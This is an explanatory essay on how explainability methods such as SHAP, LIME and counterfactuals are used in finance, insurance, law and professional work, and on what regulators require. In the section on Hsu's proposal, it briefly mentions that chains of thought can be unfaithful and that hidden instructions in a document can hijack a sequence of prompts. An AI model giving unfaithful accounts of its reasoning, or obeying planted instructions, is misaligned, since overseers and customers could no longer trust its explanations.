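Their example of a well-defined method is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. For the burst pipe claim, this might be "the claim would have succeeded if the flat had been empty for 60 days or fewer". Anyone can test that statement by changing the dates and running the model again. But a counterfactual can be well defined and still not help the policyholder, for example if the change it gives is being ten years younger.

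Their checklist for new papers includes a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that matches the objective, a concrete use, and a test with people in that setting. Because tests with people are expensive, they also propose checking whether cheaper metrics track human performance. The insurer could run its study of claims handlers once, with several explanation methods. If handlers caught more errors with the methods that scored high on comprehensiveness, the insurer could use that score to choose between later versions. If not, it would know to ignore the score for this task.

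One of the three objections the paper considers is that many existing methods are broken or misleading, so researchers should discard them and try others rather than waste effort building foundations on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests that would also apply to future methods, not necessarily theorems about existing ones. This seems right, and researchers also need some test to decide which methods to discard.

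Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. The reply is that strong foundations would bring larger, more lasting advances and avoid dead ends. This is the weakest of the replies because it is a prediction with little evidence. The survey gives the objection some support, since 76.5% of users reported real help from the methods they already had.

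The last objection is that theory often follows practice. Deep learning succeeded long before anybody could explain why, and explainability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its improving predictions on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has none. The conflicting faithfulness tests and the disagreement study support them, as does the history of probes, which companies adopted as detectors once they could count errors against labels. But that adoption didn't require agreement on what an explanation is, so the case for better evaluation is stronger than the case for formal definitions.

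The data partly support the argument. Most papers proposed a new method and only 11% contained a formal definition, but these counts do not show that the imbalance is why explanations have had little influence on practice. The survey gives more direct evidence about evaluation, because not knowing how to check quality was one of the two most common difficulties. It did not list a lack of definitions as a possible difficulty, so respondents could not confirm or reject that part of the argument.

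The other leading difficulty was making results understandable to end users. Among the nine respondents who had used only readable models, three reported this difficulty and three did not know how to check quality. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that some of these difficulties would remain even if every explanation were faithful.

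## What customers, professions and regulators ask for

Explanations are hard to make understandable partly because they have several kinds of reader. Researchers write mainly for other researchers, who can follow a graph of features or a probing result. Practitioners may have to satisfy a colleague, a client, an auditor or someone whose loan application or claim was rejected by a model. This difference in audience may explain the difference in methods, but the evidence supports that only in part, and best for consumer credit. For the explanation to hold, practitioners would have to be explaining models mostly to outsiders, and those outsiders would have to ask for something like word scores, or the law would have to require it.

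### Explanations for engineers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so described what their organisations had deployed, although a third of them were from non-profits such as universities and think tanks. Feature importance was by far the most popular technique in this second group, and Shapley values were its most common form.

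The explanations went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check a model before release. Engineers received them in five of the eight deployed uses the paper lists, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. No borrowers or policyholders received explanations.

Organisations had several reasons for keeping explanations to themselves. The explanations often disagreed with expert judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidence in the data. For example, if SHAP showed that the insurer's model rejected letters for their spelling, an engineer could repair the model, but the company would be unlikely to send the chart to the policyholder. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could have helped outsiders reconstruct private training data.

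Among the interviewed companies whose data scientists had no explainability tools, one needed to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions, and another needed to answer complaints. Financial firms had to put every model through an internal audit and saw explanations as a way to check that a model was sound. But the interviews give little support to the idea that feature attribution spread because customers asked for it, since its users were engineers. The interviews also predate chat models and cover all kinds of machine learning.

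### Trust, justification and compliance

Later studies seem to differ on why people explain models. Most people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted to justify outputs, while the users Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had more varied goals. Only three of those 34 users (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations.

The two studies' findings on compliance agree. Only one of the 15 interviewees, a data scientist at a US software company, gave it as a motive. Even the person who oversees models at a Canadian financial firm cited users' lack of trust and understanding instead.

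Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the two studies categorized answers. Dhaini and colleagues sorted their interviewees' answers with a published scheme in which "explain to justify" includes building trust and obeying the law. Moshkovitz and colleagues listed trust as a separate answer in their survey. If trust counts as justification in both studies, the shares are 87% of the interviewees and at least 59% of the survey's users. Differences between the samples may account for the rest. Most of the survey's respondents were academics, who are more likely to study patterns in data and less likely to have clients who expect an explanation.

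The interviews show little difference between the two groups, though. Nine of the ten industry experts and four of the five university researchers wanted to justify outputs. The researchers may have had only hypothetical users in mind. Consultants have to convince actual clients, and a data scientist at an AI consultancy described using explanations "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations" and reassure them.

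Rules may matter more than the low figures for compliance suggest. A client may want reassurance because a regulator will question the client later, and the data scientist who supplies the SHAP chart may never hear about the regulator. Explainability was a main requirement for seven of the 15 interviewees, including those who worked on projects in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs, where decisions affect people directly.

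### UK financial firms

Finance has the best data on which explainability methods companies use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers, for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those used at least one explainability method. Feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most common. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

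The Bank does not say whether the 72% and 64% are shares of all firms that use AI or only of those that use an explainability method. About 89 firms used AI and about 72 of them used such a method, so between 46 and 57 firms used Shapley values, which is at least half of the AI users. No other survey shows such wide use among companies.

Many of those firms may not have been explaining language models. A bank that used SHAP on its credit model but no explainability method on its chatbot would still count as a firm that explains its AI. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and usually works on tables of data, made up 32% of all AI uses, while models based on transformers made up 10%. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat systems, accounted for 17%. Firms rated 71% of their foundation-model uses as low in importance, compared with 62% of all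 uses.

In April 2026 the Bank of England announced that it would run the survey again that year, but the results do not seem to be out yet. They should show whether SHAP has kept its position as firms adopt more chat models, if the Bank separates the methods by type of model.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Two US federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to tell people why they were refused credit. *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, by Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending, gives the purposes of this requirement as transparency, preventing discrimination and letting applicants correct wrong information. Under Regulation B, which implements the first law, the notice to the applicant must state the principal reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four. Saying that the applicant's score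 was too low isn't enough.

A ranked list of factors fits this duty well. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 30% risk of default for an applicant, compared with an average of 12% for people the lender accepts. Shapley values might divide the difference of 18 percentage points like this:

| Factor | Effect on predicted risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | +9 |
| Missed payments | +6 |
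| Short credit history | +5 |
| Recent applications for credit | +1 |
| Income | −3 |

The lender can copy the four positive factors into the notice in order. Because the values add up to the whole difference, an auditor can check that the list omits no large factor.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a similar calculation for credit scores. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders made this comparison with simple scorecards long before SHAP existed, so SHAP let them adopt more complicated models and keep sending the same kind of letter. Vendors sell SHAP for this purpose. For example, Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) promotes Shapley-based methods for finding the reasons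 that lenders must give.

The duty is harder to meet when the model reads text. If a language model read an applicant's description of a small business, SHAP might give high scores to "seasonal" and "my", and somebody would have to turn those words into a reason. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, an online textbook chapter, says that a lender may get better predictions by adding a language model's embedding of a text to its credit model, but can use the embedding only if the lender can explain what it contributed. The numbers in an embedding have no labels, so the ranked list might contain "number 212".

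Chat models have a more modest role in these letters. The same chapter describes a system in which SHAP, LIME or a table of codes supplies the ranked reasons and a language model writes them up as readable text. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three language models in this role on loan data, and also had them explain the credit model's predictions themselves. The models reliably reproduced a ranking given in the prompt, but their own explanations matched the reference rankings much less well. Those references were SHAP values and model coefficients, so the test measured agreement with older methods. Even so, a lender that has to send accurate reasons would be taking a risk by letting a chat model come up with them.

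A notice can meet the legal duty without helping the applicant much. In the FCA's consumer experiment, showing people the importance of each feature made them worse at spotting some kinds of wrong decision.

### Financial supervisors and language models

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines how financial regulators could deal with models that firms cannot fully explain. It was written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper reviews guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US on model risk, the harm a firm may suffer from relying on a faulty model. Many of the guidelines imply a need for explainability without mentioning it, by requiring firms to document a model's logic, have independent staff validate the model, and make sure that managers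 understand it.

Large language models make all of this harder, because a firm that buys one usually doesn't know what data the provider trained it on, and validators may have no correct answer to compare an output with. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals useful but list familiar weaknesses, such as instability. They are equally cautious about a model's written reasoning. They say Anthropic's attribution graphs offer a glimpse of a model's intermediate steps, but don't propose that supervisors require them.

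The paper also points out the irony that the guidelines' demand for explanations is strongest for the models that are hardest to explain. Firms must apply stricter checks to riskier models, and a lack of explainability is one of the things that makes a model risky. The paper suggests that authorities could let firms use a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it clearly outperforms simpler ones and has safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic shut-off.

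Insurance supervisors have come closest to officially endorsing SHAP and LIME. Guidance from their international association, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI provided they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. It also allows for simpler models, or for more human oversight where an insurer cannot get the explanation it wants. The guidance calls explainability especially important for claims decisions, which would include the burst pipe. One example message tells a driver that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Such a message is easy to write when the model's input is a table of facts about a driver, but much harder when it is a 500-word letter.

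US regulators have since moved the other way. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the model-risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The revised guidance generally applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, because the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), one of the three agencies, considers them too new and fast-changing. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), another of the agencies said banks would face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply.

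Some of the financial firms in the 2020 interviews had the 2011 guidance in mind when they described using explanations in audits. The agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Lenders must still give refused applicants a reason, because that duty comes from separate laws. But US model-risk guidance no longer gives banks a reason to run SHAP or any other explainability method on an internal chatbot.

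### Hsu's alternative

Michael Hsu, acting comptroller of the OCC until February 2025, wants regulators to stop asking banks to interpret generative models. In *AI Actionability Over Interpretability*, Hsu (2025) proposes that banks instead set up their systems so that staff can find and fix the cause when something goes wrong. This approach relies on chains of thought, logs of what agents do, and splitting a task into a fixed sequence of prompts. A Risk.net news report, *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*, describes it as more decision-focused.

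Hsu's essay *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* applies the same idea to detecting money laundering. A bank's compliance team writes ten prompts instead of just asking a model whether a transaction is suspicious. One prompt is for summarising the transaction, another is for marking each item on a list of warning signs as true or false, and the last is for giving a recommendation with reasons. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can look for the step that failed and rewrite its prompt.

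This resembles the way an engineer used the insurer's run log to find the outdated policy clause, and it has the same strengths. But one of the ten prompts asks for a risk score from 0 to 100 and the five main drivers "with weight percentages". The model can write that an overseas transfer contributed 40%, and nothing ensures that the number reflects the model's computation. A reader used to SHAP charts could mistake the percentage for a measurement. Hsu acknowledges that chains of thought can be unfaithful, that logs can be incomplete, and that hidden instructions in a document can hijack a sequence of prompts.

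In the podcast transcript *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026), Hsu recalls asking three banks how they handled what was basically the same AI product. One treated it as a model, one as software and one as a purchase from a supplier. The explanation a bank expects may therefore depend on which department receives the product.

Hsu advises Anthropic on policy and is a partner at a venture capital firm, according to a speaker biography for OSFF London, so he has some interest in banks adopting AI. His argument still seems sound for a bank that wants to repair its own systems. It is less useful to customers, because someone whose account the bank froze still needs a reason and a way to object after the bank has fixed the faulty step.

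### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. When such decisions are made, Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

The word "solely" limits these rights. In the UK survey, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, and the insurer could argue that a claims handler signs every rejection. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read the rule more broadly, deciding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

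In February 2025 the court ruled on what the information must contain, in a case about a phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

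The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret their output, and to supply instructions. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Neither these articles nor the GDPR names a technique.

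Article 86 concerns the decision as a whole, so a company might be able to answer without explaining the model's computation. The insurer could write that a model compared the letter with clause 14, a handler reviewed the result, and the 104 days without an occupant decided the matter. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, similarly separates explaining a model from explaining the process around it, and argues that companies can already explain most generative AI decisions about as well as human ones. That standard is reasonable for describing a procedure, but a company could meet it with the handler's sentence about the 104 days even if the model had reacted to the letter's spelling.

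The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it may have little effect before those dates. The listed uses include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but apparently not home insurance claims, so the policyholder with the burst pipe would probably have to rely on the GDPR and insurance law.

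### Doctors, policy researchers and fact-checkers

Professionals who use a model's output in their work ask for more than the law requires. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who study models for decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and they typically looked at the five to eight most influential features in a prediction. Eleven said they understood how LIME worked, and none understood the details of any other method.

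The interviewees liked getting some insight into an opaque model, but 24 disliked being unable to ask follow-up questions and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" Almost all wanted to question the model in conversation, as they would a colleague, and 24 brought up some kind of dialogue before the interviewers asked about it.

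The interviewees were experienced users of explanation tools and had research interests, so other doctors might want something simpler. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. Chat models now offer the conversation the interviewees imagined, but not the accuracy estimate they wanted with it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a system that makes explanations of a model easier to get by letting people ask for them in conversation. Unlike a chat model that explains itself, the system bases its answers on tests of the model. In their example, a doctor asks why a model rated certain women over 65 at high risk of lung cancer. The system runs an explanation method, reports that smoking and living in a large city mattered most, and states how well the explanation fits the model. When the doctor is surprised about the city, the system changes that feature and finds that the prediction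 flips for 4 of 15 women. An insurer could build something similar for its classifier, with a chat model choosing which words to remove from the letter and describing the result.

In *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren and colleagues interviewed professional fact-checkers about automated tools that judge whether a claim is true. The fact-checkers wanted to follow the path from evidence to verdict, see the specific sources, and know where the tool was uncertain or lacked information, so that others could repeat the check. Highlighting words in the claim would give them little of this, though citations would at least help with the sources.

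Both groups want to check a model's answer, and neither study found demand for sparse autoencoders or circuits. Such methods might still help, for example by supplying the uncertainty estimate, as long as professionals didn't have to read the features.

### Do rules keep the older methods in use?

Rules probably help keep SHAP in use for credit decisions based on tabular data. US lenders must produce short lists of reasons, Shapley values supply such lists, and auditors are used to reading them. A lender that switched methods would still need to produce these lists and persuade its own lawyers that the new reasons were accurate.

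Elsewhere the rules mostly permit the older methods. Content moderators and face-recognition engineers were using feature importance in 2020, though they had no comparable duty to send out reasons. Few people in either later study named compliance as a motive, and users in the survey chose methods mainly for their ease of use or popularity.

Unclear rules may lead companies to choose explainability methods that regulators have already seen, because they don't know what else regulators will accept. Some industry experts told Dhaini and colleagues that they struggled to work out what laws such as the AI Act require, and wanted precise specifications. UK firms seem less worried. At meetings with a UK regulator in late 2025, banks and insurers broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set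 Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

None of these rules prevents a firm from using research methods. The analysis of internal states that Tatsat and Shater developed at Barclays could help a bank's own risk staff, who have the time and training to interpret it, but a customer whom the bank turns down would still need a reason in plain language. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think guidelines need not be specific to any technology, as long as authorities update them regularly. Firms would then choose their own methods, and supervisors would need to be able to judge those choices.
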